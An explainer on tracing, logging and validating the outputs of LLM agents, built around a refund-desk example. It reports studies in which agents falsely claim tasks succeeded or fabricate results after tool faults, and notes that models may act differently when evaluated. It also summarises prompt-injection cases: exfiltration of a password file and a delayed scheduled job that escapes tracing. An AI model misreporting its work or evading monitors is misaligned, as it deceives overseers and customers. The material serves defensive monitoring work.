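# Observability and output validation for LLM agents

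## What an agent does, and what it means to observe and to verify it

Observability means recording what a system did in enough detail that someone can reconstruct it later. Output validation means checking what the system produced before anyone relies on it. Engineers developed both for ordinary programs, which follow fixed instructions and usually stop with an error when something breaks. An LLM agent is a large language model that works through a task by calling software tools. Unlike these programs, it chooses its own steps and often finishes a failed task without raising an error.

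### Models, harnesses and runs

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) formally defines the model as a function from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary. To write a sentence, software samples one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and applies the function again. Because of the sampling, the same request can lead to different texts. The model produces only text, so it cannot look up an order or move money.

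A second piece of software, the harness, acts on the model's text. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agentic LLM as a model plus a harness, the code that builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls external tools and keeps track of state. The terms are not settled. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), some authors use "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before the model starts and "harness" for the software that then runs the model, though in practice the two overlap. An agent is therefore a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result each time, until it stops.

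Take an online shop that has put an agent on its support desk. A customer writes "please refund the broken lamp from my last order". The harness places this message in a prompt, together with the shop's instructions and a list of available tools, and the model's output contains a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run a function:

```
{"name": "lookup_last_order", "arguments": {"customer": "C-204"}}
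```

So far the model has only written text in an agreed format. The harness then parses the text, runs the function that looks up the order, and appends the result to what the model reads next. The result is order 7312, which contains two lamps, one at 40 euros and one at 65 euros, both delivered 12 days ago. Another tool call fetches the refund policy, which allows refunds within 30 days and requires human approval for any refund above 50 euros. Further calls may request the approval and issue the refund. Finally, the agent tells the customer what it did and stops. Everything from the customer's message to that final report is one run.

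Both lamps fall within the 30 days, so the order is not too old. But the message does not identify the broken lamp, and whether approval is needed depends on which one it is.

### Failure without an error

Web services answer each request with a status code, and 200 is the usual code for success. It shows that the service handled the request, but not whether the request should have been sent. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to keep agents running reliably, describes a medical scheduling agent with this problem. A patient asks to move an appointment but to keep the old one until a new slot is certain. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call can return a success code, so a monitor that watches for errors has nothing to flag.

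Sometimes the service is at fault. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the term "silent API failure" for a response that looks successful but does not answer the request. An API is the interface through which one program calls another. The agent then bases its reasoning on the bad response.

AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, lists nine kinds of agent failure that can occur while the dashboard shows a healthy system, among them stale information, a misread tool result and a run that stops early and reports success. Conventional monitoring wasn't designed to catch these. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) distinguish operational monitoring, which checks whether a system maintains consistent service across its infrastructure, from functionality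 monitoring, which checks whether it continues to work as intended. The clinic's calendar would pass the operational check even on the day the patient lost the appointment.

### Four activities that people confuse

A team that says it "checks" its agent may mean any of four things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. Observing means recording the prompts, the tool calls and their results, in order. Engineers call the linked record of a run a trace, and each timed step within it a span. Validating form means checking that an output is well formed, for instance that a refund call contains an order number and a positive amount. Verifying the outcome means establishing whether the agent did the task, generally by checking the state of the world after the run, such as the shop's payment records. Explaining means finding out why the agent chose one action over another.

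An agent's trace can be complete even when its result is wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of an expense agent whose trace shows a normal path from reading the receipt, through classification and a policy check, to reimbursement, with every span completing successfully. The agent had classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity, and the company paid for it. To catch the error, someone reading the trace would still have to know that a sightseeing tour is not a conference activity.

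Correct form does not guarantee a correct result either. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) queried a commercial people-search service, varying only the spelling and format of the search terms. The service returned 28,417 results for the seniority "vp" but none for "vice_president", which was not in the vendor's vocabulary. Both responses carried a success code. The published description of the interface allowed any text in that field, so no automatic check of form could have caught the error. In full agent runs against services of this kind, the models detected the problem in 12 percent of cases. In 41 percent, they told the user that something did not exist when it did.

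A check of form can also reject a right answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results. One cause was a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the grading and other faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95 percent.

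Verifying the outcome does not show how the agent reached it. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk whose refund tool, like a real payment service, pays out whether or not the agent has checked that the customer is eligible. If the agent skips the check but happens to refund the right amount, the payment and the reply to the customer are identical to those in a run that included the check. Anyone who looks only at the payment records will pass both runs, and will not learn whether the agent paid because the customer was entitled to the money or simply because the customer asked.

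An agent can give an explanation for a task it did not complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what agents told customers with the state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, did worst, reporting success in 79 percent of its failed runs. In its reasoning, it tended to argue that the task was complete when it could have checked. The reasons a model writes down also may not be what caused its choice.

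### Before release and after, one result and many

Before release, teams test an agent on prepared cases in a controlled setting, where a mistaken refund costs nothing. After release, they monitor live runs with real customers. Rao and colleagues argue that testing before release cannot replace this monitoring. Controlled settings leave out much of the variety of real use, and a model may behave differently on the same input from one run to the next. Some models also appear able to detect when they are being evaluated, so they may act differently after release.

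Anthropic lists the lack of ground truth for grading among the drawbacks of production monitoring. In a test of the lamp request, the tester has decided beforehand which lamp is broken, but on a live run only the customer knows. Finding an oracle, a source of the right answer, is therefore a separate problem.

A separate distinction is between tests and evaluations. A test checks one result against a fixed requirement, such as that no refund above 50 euros goes out without approval, and gives a pass or fail. An evaluation scores many runs to estimate how often the agent gets things right. *Evals are not tests* (Panayotov, 2026) describes the contrast as verifying an obligation versus estimating a tendency, and gives a sample report in which an agent cites every figure correctly in 298 of 300 sets of findings. Even at that rate, a shop that issued 10,000 refunds a month would get about 67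 of them wrong, and the score would not identify any of them. But Anthropic defines an evaluation as "a test for an AI system", so the label alone does not show which of the two a team has carried out.

Rates also mislead in ways that verdicts do not. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds on 75 percent of them will succeed three times in a row only about 42 percent of the time (0.75³), which is closer to what a repeat customer experiences. A rate also applies only to the population it describes. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST separates accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from estimated accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. If an agent handles 95 of 100 test refund requests, 95 percent is its known score on those requests but only an estimate of its score on next month's, and the quality of that estimate depends on how similar the two sets are.

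The shop can use either method at either point. For example, it can test a single live refund against the approval rule as it happens, and evaluate a sample of last week's live runs.

### How the lamp refund can go wrong

A person at a support desk would probably settle the lamp request in a couple of minutes. An agent could fail at it in at least five ways, some much more visible than others.

A malformed call is the easiest failure to notice. Wang and colleagues print the log of a refund agent that correctly found a customer eligible for a refund of 1,299, but labelled the fields "reason" and "amount" where the refund service expected "refund_reason_code" and "refund_amount". The service rejected the request with an error code, so the customer got no refund. A more lenient service might be worse. Li and colleagues found services that ignore search filters they cannot interpret and run the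 search anyway. A refund service built that way could ignore an unreadable item number and refund the full 105 euros for order 7312.

Then the agent may refund the wrong lamp. Here every call is well formed and every service does what the harness requested. The mistake is in matching "the broken lamp" to a line of the order. The policy makes this mistake more consequential, because a refund for the 40-euro lamp needs no approval, so no human sees the case. Public benchmarks contain similar problems. *LedgerAgent* (2026) works through a retail task in which a customer wants to return "the more expensive one" and have the money go to a credit card. The agent identifies the right item, a tablet at $989.70, but promises a refund to the card, which the policy forbids because the customer had paid with a gift card. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support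 task in which the agent has to act on the right one of two similar-looking customer accounts.

An agent can issue a refund twice without misunderstanding the request. The payment service carries out the first call, but its confirmation gets lost on the way back, so the agent sees a timeout and tries again. Each call is valid on its own, but together they refund the customer twice. Recovering the money afterwards may not undo everything. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues with 32 simulated tasks, some of them order updates, each update left a permanent audit record. Letting the agent repair its work after a failed final check raised the share of runs with a correct end state from 25 to 99 percent. But the share of runs free of unsafe operations stayed at 50 percent, because a repair could not erase an action the agent had already taken.

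Suppose instead that the 65-euro lamp is the broken one, and the agent refunds it without asking anyone. The customer receives the right sum, once, for the right item. The approval is missing, but the payment and the reply may not show that. Such hidden violations seem to be common. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs by three models that a customer-service benchmark had scored as successes, and found that between 27 and 78 percent of them contained a violation, such as a breach of policy or a false statement to the customer. A language model did most of that grading, so the exact range deserves some caution.

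Finally, the agent may tell the customer that the refund is on its way when no refund exists. Advani describes an airline agent that said it had processed a $686 refund, though the database had no record of one. Such false reports made up 45 percent of failed runs in the airline tasks and 47 percent in the retail tasks, but only 3 percent in the telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the actual state independently. Advani classified the runs by matching phrases in the closing message, and human readers agreed with the classification in 91.5 percent of a sample of 200.

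The problem extends beyond customer service. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents given a single attempt at computer-aided design tasks declared themselves done in 153 of 156 cases, but only 64.1 percent of those declarations were true. Broken tools also appear to lead to false reports. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6 to 26 percent of runs with a deliberately introduced tool fault ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. In the lamp case, the customer would read that 40 euros were coming, close the conversation, and perhaps notice weeks later that the money had not arrived.

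## Recording a run: traces, spans and where to capture them

When the customer with the missing 40 euros writes back, someone at the shop has to reconstruct a run that ended weeks ago. The model stores nothing from it, and the harness discarded the prompt when the run finished. The shop has only what it recorded at the time, so it has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

### The parts of a trace

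OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats and software for monitoring data, specifies that each span has a name, a start time, an end time, its own ID, and attributes, which are named values such as a token count. Each span also has a trace ID, which is the same for every span in the run, and a parent span ID, which identifies the step that contains it. The exception is the first span, called the root, which has no parent.

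Services send their spans separately, often out of order. The tracing software collects the spans that share a trace ID and builds a tree by finding the root and attaching every other span to its parent. Parent links are more reliable than timestamps for working out this structure, because the clocks of two machines can differ by more than the duration of a fast tool call.

None of this settles what to call things. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, recounts how several tracing libraries invented their own attribute names in 2023 and early 2024. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, which are still in development, are an attempt at one shared vocabulary. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the creation and invocation of agents, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls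 and tool executions. Suppose the support agent decides that the 40-euro lamp is the broken one. Under these conventions the run has eight spans, shown here with short identifiers, start times and durations:

```
s1  invoke_agent refund-desk               0.0 s   9.6 s
s2  ├─ chat desk-model                     0.0 s   1.4 s
s3  ├─ execute_tool lookup_last_order      1.4 s   0.2 s
s4  ├─ chat desk-model                     1.6 s   1.5 s
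s5  ├─ execute_tool get_refund_policy      3.1 s   0.1 s
s6  ├─ chat desk-model                     3.2 s   3.6 s
s7  ├─ execute_tool issue_refund           6.8 s   0.9 s
s8  └─ chat desk-model                     7.7 s   1.9 s
```

Each name consists of an operation and its object. The details are in the attributes, here for one span of each kind:

```
s1  gen_ai.operation.name      = invoke_agent
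    gen_ai.provider.name       = openai
    gen_ai.agent.name          = refund-desk
    gen_ai.conversation.id     = conv-881

s6  gen_ai.operation.name      = chat
    gen_ai.provider.name       = openai
    gen_ai.request.model       = desk-model
    gen_ai.usage.input_tokens  = 3120
    gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 210

s7  gen_ai.operation.name      = execute_tool
    gen_ai.tool.name           = issue_refund
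    gen_ai.tool.call.id        = call-3
    gen_ai.tool.call.arguments = {"order": 7312, "item": 1, "amount": 40}
    gen_ai.tool.call.result    = {"status": "ok"}
```

The conventions give every attribute a requirement level: required, required under a stated condition, recommended, or opt-in. The operation name is required on all three spans, while the arguments and result of a tool call are opt-in. A separate attribute, `gen_ai.response.model`, records the model that generated the response, because it may differ from the model the harness requested.

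The model call s6 led to the refund s7, but the two spans are siblings in the tree rather than parent and child, because the harness ran both on behalf of the agent. The tool call ID links them, since it appears in both the model's output and the tool span. If the shop doesn't record the model's output, only the order of the spans suggests that s6 led to s7.

### Passing the context along

Within one process, the tracing library usually keeps track of the current span by itself. When a step crosses into another process, the caller has to send the identifiers with the request. For web requests, W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a standard header for this purpose:

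```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

The header contains a version number, a 16-byte trace ID, the 8-byte ID of the calling span and a byte of flags. The only flag defined so far signals that the caller may have recorded this request. When the refund tool calls the payment service, the service keeps the trace ID and records a span whose parent is the span named in the header. If the service then calls a bank, it puts the ID of its own span in the header. The shop can therefore follow a refund from the customer's message to the bank, even if three companies run the software in between.

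Sub-agents work the same way, for example if the shop moves the policy check to a second agent. OpenTelemetry distinguishes an agent that runs in the same process as its caller (span kind `INTERNAL`) from one that runs as a remote service (span kind `CLIENT`). A later version of the same document makes these two separate span types and adds another for a whole workflow. If the agent is remote, the caller has to send the trace context with the request. If the harness hands the work over through a job queue, there may be no web header to carry the context, so the harness has to write the identifiers into the queued message.

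Some spans are related in ways that don't fit a tree. A manager may approve a refund the next morning, after the original request has ended. The approval's span can then carry a link, which Dash0, a monitoring vendor, describes as a reference to another span outside the parent-child model. A customer who returns an hour later starts a new run with a new trace, and only the conversation ID connects the two traces. Honeycomb, another vendor, therefore requires that ID on every span in a conversation. It also tells its clients to give each agent a unique name if they run several.

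### Where, what and how to log

Developers who use a standard format still have to decide how much to record. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026 and divides logging choices into where, what and how to log.

"Where" has three levels. Logging at the level of the run connects all the steps of one task. Logging at the level of the call records each model or tool call. Logging of communication records what passes between agents, or between an agent and another system, including who delegated what to whom. For "what", the survey has five kinds of information, which the refund run and the OpenTelemetry text of April 2026 can illustrate:

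| What to log | In the refund run | On OpenTelemetry's agent, model and tool spans |
|---|---|---|
| Execution context | Which agent acted, in which conversation | Agent name and conversation ID, when available |
| Inputs and results | The message, the order, the item and amount refunded | Opt-in |
| Runtime metadata | 9.6 seconds, tokens used | Times on every span; token counts recommended |
| Reasoning | Why the agent chose the 40-euro lamp | No attribute of its own |
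| Permissions | The right to refund up to 50 euros without approval | No attribute of its own |

The two empty rows match what Wang, Sun and colleagues found in their survey of the research literature. Existing approaches generally record inputs, outputs, timing and context, but fewer record reasoning or the permissions that governed an action. Their explanation is that software can observe a call and its duration directly, but someone has to deliberately expose the reasoning or attach the permission. Records of exchanges between agents are also patchy. The log of a handover must preserve who took part and how they were related, as well as what happened at both ends.

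These findings rest on the 16 studies in the survey that deal mainly with logging. The survey excluded industrial documentation and papers that merely introduce a tool, so it describes what researchers have built better than what companies run. Still, the consequence for the shop is fairly clear. Say it raises its approval limit from 50 to 75 euros in March. If nobody logged the limit in force for each refund, a 65-euro refund made without approval in February will look legitimate to an auditor in April. Later analysis can only infer the missing information. Watson, one of the systems in the survey, reconstructs possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs, but the result is only a hypothesis about what happened in the run.

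The two methods of recording a run are instrumentation built into the harness and interception at a boundary that the agent's actions have to cross. Most of the surveyed approaches use instrumentation, and only a few combine both.

### Instrumentation inside the harness

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a Python package that adds logging to an agent without changing the agent's code. At start-up, the package replaces each of the agent's public methods with a wrapper. When the harness calls a method, the wrapper creates a span ID under the current trace ID, logs a "start" event with a summary of the arguments, and runs the original method. It then logs a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result. If the method fails, the wrapper logs the error and passes it on, so the program behaves as it would have without the wrapper.

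The package sorts records into three "surfaces". The operational surface holds these method calls. The cognitive surface holds prompts, outputs and any reasoning the model wrote between recognisable markers. The contextual surface holds exchanges with databases, files and web services, which the package captures by patching the common Python libraries for them. Every record has an identifier, a timestamp, a trace ID and a span ID, so a reader can move from a piece of reasoning to the database query that followed. The package writes operational and cognitive records to a local file and can also export them as OpenTelemetry spans, while contextual records go mainly to OpenTelemetry.

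AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low, since a successful call produces two events and the wrapper exports them in batches, but they give no measurement. Two of their design choices need thought before using them for payments. The wrapper logs summaries of arguments and results, which may omit the item number that distinguishes one lamp from the other. A logging failure also never blocks the agent, which is sensible for a chatbot but here means that a refund can go through with no record.

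A more basic limit is that a wrapper records only what passes through it. If an agent can run shell commands, one command may start a script that opens files and contacts servers, but the trace will contain a single successful tool call.

### Interception from outside

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) address that limit in *AgentSight*. They argue that agent frameworks change often, but every agent has to use the network to reach its model and the operating system to act on the machine. Their tool records both with eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. One set of probes copies prompts and responses in readable form at the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic. Another records system calls, the requests a program makes to open a file, start another program or connect to a server.

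This gives two streams, one of model text and one of system events, and AgentSight has to work out which response led to which event. It uses three clues. The first is whether the event came from the agent's process or from one it started. The second is timing, with a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response. The third is shared content, such as a file name that appears in both the response and the system call. A second language model then checks the combined trace for suspicious behaviour. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the attack.

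Zheng and colleagues measured the overhead with Claude Code, a coding agent. Their tool added 3.4 percent to the time for understanding a code repository, 4.9 percent for writing code and 0.4 percent for compiling, an average of 2.9 percent. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, repeated the comparison on another machine with similar tasks and got 4.5, 2.5 and 1.7 percent, which also averages 2.9. The individual figures are less reliable than that agreement suggests, because each is a mean of three or five runs and an agent may take a different number of turns each time. In one of the later tests, compilation was 0.1 percent faster with a stripped-down tracer than with none, which can only be noise. The overhead for coding tasks seems to be a few percent, but neither group tested anything like a busy support desk.

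The clues also fail when an effect comes late. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that, on an attacker's request, adds an hourly job to the system's scheduler. An hour later, the scheduler starts a program that connects to the attacker. AgentSight cannot link the program to the agent, because the program doesn't descend from the agent's process and the timing window has closed. Bao and colleagues' own tool, AgentLoupe, labels every file or network connection that the agent touches and passes the label on to any process that later uses it. In two case studies, it traced the delayed action back to the original exchange. Its overhead was between 4.5 and 8 percent of running time, and the researchers haven't yet measured how often the labels spread too far or get lost.

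Kernel probes are probably the wrong tool for the shop. Its agent can't run arbitrary programs, and if a vendor hosts the agent, the shop has no access to the machine. A gateway, a service that all calls to the payment system must pass through, would suit the shop better. It logs each refund, whichever agent or harness requested it. The gateway doesn't record the customer's message, but if the harness sends the `traceparent` header, the gateway's record joins the harness's trace.

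### Why prompts and outputs are a separate setting

By default, an OpenTelemetry trace of the lamp refund shows that `issue_refund` ran for 0.9 seconds without an error. It doesn't show which lamp or how much money, because OpenTelemetry instrumentation records arguments, results, system instructions and messages only if the team opts in.

OpenTelemetry's conventions offer three patterns for recording content, which is often large, may be sensitive and can fall under privacy rules. The people who keep a service running also shouldn't necessarily be able to read what customers write. The default is to record no content. The second pattern puts the content on the spans, which suits testing before release. The third stores the content elsewhere, under its own access controls, and puts only a reference on the span. The conventions recommend this for production where volume or privacy is a concern.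 The April 2026 text leaves the format of these references open, so one product may not be able to use a reference written by another.

A trace without content can still be used to find slow tools and count tokens, but not to check whether a refund was for the right lamp. A team that wants to verify outcomes from its traces has to turn on content capture, at least for tool arguments and results, and deal with the privacy questions this raises.

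### Storage and sampling

Content also accounts for most of the storage bill. Suppose a busier platform handles 100,000 runs a day, with 40 spans per run and 30 KB per span. Each run takes 1.2 MB, so the platform stores 120 GB a day, or about 3.6 TB a month.

A step can easily reach thirty kilobytes because the harness typically sends the model the whole history at each call, and the span records all of it. If the first prompt has *p* kilobytes and each further call adds *d*, then *n* model calls store *np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 kilobytes of prompts. With 20 calls, a first prompt of 12 KB and 5 KB added each time, that is 240 + 950 = 1,190 KB, almost the entire 1.2 MB. Doubling the number of calls to 40 multiplies the total by about 3.7. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards would take 107 KB per run, or 10.7 GB a day.

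The usual way to reduce storage further is sampling, or keeping only some of the traces. In head-based sampling, the software decides at the root span whether to keep a trace and passes the decision on in the `traceparent` flag. Keeping 1 percent of runs cuts 120 GB to 1.2 GB, but it also loses most traces of rare failures. If one run in 10,000 refunds the wrong item, the platform makes 10 such mistakes a day and keeps a trace of one about every ten days. When a particular customer complains, there is a 99 percent chance that the trace was not kept.

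Dash0 explains that in tail-based sampling, a collector holds the spans until it can evaluate the complete trace, and then keeps or drops it. A common rule is to keep traces with errors or unusual delays. This works well for ordinary software, but an agent that refunds the wrong lamp produces no error and no delay. Keeping every run that contains an `issue_refund` span would be better, and the storage is manageable at 6 GB a day if one run in twenty issues a refund. But this rule would drop a run in which the agent promised a refund and never issued one. It is safer to select runs by what the customer asked for and add a random sample of everything else. A run that pauses for hours until a manager approves it may also last longer than the collector can hold its spans in memory.

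Any sampling rule must apply to whole traces. W3C warns that when each component makes its own random choice, every trace ends up in fragments. However, the sampling flag in the header is only advisory, and a service under heavy load may ignore it. OpenTelemetry partly addresses this by recommending that software that uploads content to external storage do so regardless of the sampling decision. The shop could then sample its spans and still have the text of every conversation.

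### Signs of a broken trace

A damaged trace can look like a complete trace of a simpler run, so it helps to know the symptoms.

An orphan span has a parent ID that matches no recorded span. This can happen when one component samples differently from the rest or an export fails. A crash can also orphan spans, because tracing software commonly sends a span only once it has ended, and the root span ends last. A related symptom is a second root span. If a proxy removes the `traceparent` header, the payment service starts a new trace, and the refund is recorded with no connection to any customer request. Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns that one layer that doesn't follow the conventions can break the whole chain.

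Missing sub-agents are harder to spot because no span in the trace refers to them. The best clue is unexplained time, such as a tool span that lasts 40 seconds and has no children. Another clue is a mismatch in token counts. If the model provider bills for 60,000 tokens and the spans add up to 25,000, some model calls went unrecorded. Some libraries also record tool calls as attributes on the parent span instead of as separate spans, which loses each call's timing and error status.

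Truncated content usually shows up as messages that all stop at the same length, or as JSON that breaks off in the middle. Storage systems limit attribute size, and long prompts exceed the limit first. This often cuts off the end of the prompt, which contains the latest tool result. An answer can also break off because the model reached its token limit. In that case, `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` contains "length", and the stored text is everything the model produced.

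Groves points out that if a dashboard looks for one attribute name while the library writes another, it will show zero tokens without any error. He also found a library that sends numbers as text, so the receiving system has to convert every token count before adding them.

When a framework already produces spans and a team adds a wrapper that does the same, each step may appear twice. Two `issue_refund` spans could mean one refund recorded twice or two refunds. Different tool call IDs suggest that the model generated two calls. The same ID suggests double recording, but the harness may also have repeated a single call after a timeout, so only the payment records can show how many refunds were issued.

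A script can catch much of this by checking that each trace has one root, that every parent ID exists, and that every tool call in a model's output has a matching tool span. Groves also recommends Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that compares attributes with the official list. The shop can also send a test request through the live system every hour. If the lamp request should produce eight spans and the trace has six, something broke since the last test.

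## Checking the form of an output: schemas, constrained decoding and retries

A trace shows a malformed refund call only after the call has run. But a tool call is text until the harness executes it, so the harness can check the call first and block it if it is malformed. This check requires an exact description of a well-formed refund call.

### A schema for the refund call

Models usually write tool calls in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. JSON Schema is a language for stating which fields a piece of JSON must have and which values they may take. The shop could describe the arguments of `issue_refund` like this:

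```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order":  {"type": "integer"},
    "item":   {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
    "amount": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0}
  },
  "required": ["order", "item", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

All three fields have to be present, no others may appear, and the amount has to be a number above zero. A validator is a program that compares a piece of JSON with a schema. If the broken lamp is item 1, at 40 euros, a validator would treat six possible calls as follows:

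```
{"order": 7312, "amount": 40}                       rejected: no item
{"order": 7312, "item": 1, "amount": "40 euros"}    rejected: amount is text
{"order": 7312, "item": 1, "refund_amount": 40}     rejected: wrong field name
{"order": 7312, "item": 1, "amount": 40}            accepted
{"order": 7312, "item": 1, "amount": 4000}          accepted: 100 times the price
{"order": 7312, "item": 2, "amount": 65}            accepted: wrong lamp
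```

The last two calls have the right form, and the schema contains nothing about order 7312 that could show they are wrong. The shop could cap the amount at 105 euros, the value of the whole order, which would stop the refund of 4,000 euros. The refund for the wrong lamp would still go through, because 2 is a valid item number and 65 euros is that item's price.

### Prompting and retrying

The simplest way to get calls that fit the schema is to put the schema in the prompt and ask for them. How well this works varies a lot. The GDELT Project's *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output* reports that with some prompts, as many as half of the JSON objects were invalid. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. When the prompt asked for JSON, 65 percent of the outputs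 were valid. Today's largest models probably do much better.

Even a small error rate adds up because an agent makes many calls. If 98 percent of calls are valid and errors are independent, the chance that 20 calls are all valid is only 67 percent (0.98²⁰).

A retry loop reduces these failures. The harness validates each output and, if validation fails, sends the error message back to the model and requests a new output, up to some limit. With one retry, a call fails only if both attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, the probability of this is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the chance that all 20 calls are valid rises to about 99 percent (0.9996²⁰).

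In practice the attempts often aren't independent, because the cause of the first failure is usually still present on the second. The prompt may describe a field ambiguously, or the output may be too long for the token limit and get cut off again. If the harness always takes the most likely token, repeating the same prompt will produce much the same text. If half of all retries fail, 1 percent of calls remain invalid, and the chance of 20 valid calls is 82 percent. If the 2 percent of calls that fail are all requests the model always gets wrong, retrying doesn't help and the chance stays at 67 percent. A team can measure this by counting how often retries succeed in its traces. An informative error message should help, since it gives the model information it lacked on the first attempt.

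Retries can also do harm. Suppose the model omitted the item number because the customer never identified the lamp. The validator reports a missing field, the harness prompts the model again, and the model can satisfy the schema by guessing 1 or 2, which hides the missing information. To avoid this, the schema should include a value for "unclear", which the harness turns into a question to the customer.

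Retrying after a validation error does not repeat a payment, because the harness rejects the invalid call before it reaches the payment service. But repeating a valid call after a timeout can refund the customer twice.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents invalid outputs instead of detecting them. While the model generates text, a program called a grammar engine rules out every token that would break the schema.

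The engine first translates the schema into a form that it can follow one token at a time. For a flat schema like the one above, this can be a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving from one to the next. Schemas that allow nesting to any depth need a grammar, because the engine has to remember which brackets are still open. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the loop that follows:

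1. The engine updates its state with the text generated so far.
2. From that state it works out the set *A* of tokens that may come next.
3. The model computes its probability *p*(*v*) for every token *v* in the vocabulary.
4. The engine removes the tokens outside *A* and rescales the rest.
5. The software samples a token and appends it, and the loop repeats until it samples the token that marks the end.

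The rescaling in step 4 makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again:

```
p'(v) = p(v) / (sum of p(u) over all u in A)    if v is in A
p'(v) = 0                                       otherwise
```

Suppose the text so far ends with `"amount": ` and the model gives probability 0.5 to the token `40`, 0.1 to `65` and 0.4 to `"40`, which would begin a string. The schema requires a number, so the set of allowed tokens, *A*, contains `40` and `65`. Their new probabilities are 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and 0.1/0.6 = 0.17.

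### How masking can change the answer

A constrained decoding engine checks only whether a token can still lead to some valid output. It doesn't account for the probability the model assigns to that output, so it can change which complete output is most likely.

Suppose a model writes two words. The first is "refund" with probability 0.6 or "ask" with probability 0.4. After "refund", the second word is "nothing" with probability 0.8 or "lamp" with probability 0.2. After "ask", it is "customer" with probability 0.9 or "manager" with probability 0.1. The schema allows only "refund lamp" and "ask customer".

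| Whole output | Model alone | With masking at each step | Valid outputs, rescaled as wholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund nothing | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| refund lamp | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| ask customer | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| ask manager | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Without masking, the model is three times as likely to produce "ask customer" as "refund lamp", the only other valid output. With masking, "refund lamp" becomes the more likely of the two. The engine leaves the probabilities of "refund" and "ask" at 0.6 and 0.4 because either word can start a valid output. After "refund", it allows only "lamp", so "refund lamp" gets the full 0.6. Without masking, most of that 0.6 would have gone to "refund nothing".

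*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. If *Z*ₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *t*, masking divides the probability of a valid output by the product of all the *Z*ₜ along its path. For "refund lamp" this is 0.12/0.2 = 0.6, and for "ask customer" it is 0.36/0.9 = 0.4. The last column of the table shows the probabilities an ideal method would produce. Lee and colleagues explain that sampling exactly from this distribution is intractable for real models, so researchers have developed approximations.

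No *Z*ₜ in the formula exceeds 1, so masking never lowers the probability of a valid output. In the toy example, it raises the probability of "ask customer" from 0.36 to 0.40. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that constrained decoding cannot reduce accuracy, provided that the right answer fits the schema and that the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same.

For an agent that moves money, however, it also matters whether a wrong output is rejected or carried out. Suppose the right action is to ask the customer. Without masking, the harness receives "refund lamp" 12 percent of the time and an invalid output, which it can reject, 52 percent of the time. With masking, it receives "refund lamp" 60 percent of the time and carries it out, so outputs that would have been rejected become wrong payments. The shop can prevent this particular mistake by adding "refund nothing" to the schema. In general,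 a schema should allow every answer the model might reasonably give.

Geng and colleagues describe a numerical version of the problem. If a model is about to write "89,000" where the right answer is 89000, the engine blocks the comma, and the model may then add an extra zero, giving 890000.

### How well the engines work

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 JSON schemas, mostly from real software, and tested six engines on them. They call a schema covered if the engine accepts it and the resulting output complies with it. The compliance rate is the share of accepted schemas whose output complies. The table gives the results for 1,707 function-call schemas, which are closest to the refund call, and for 1,240 schemas with 100 to 500 fields each.

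| Engine | Function calls: covered | Function calls: compliance | Large schemas: covered | Large schemas: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 90% | 90% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 98% | 41% | 69% |
| Llama.cpp | 95% | 97% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 93% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 95% | 96% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 86% | 100% | under 1% | not reported |

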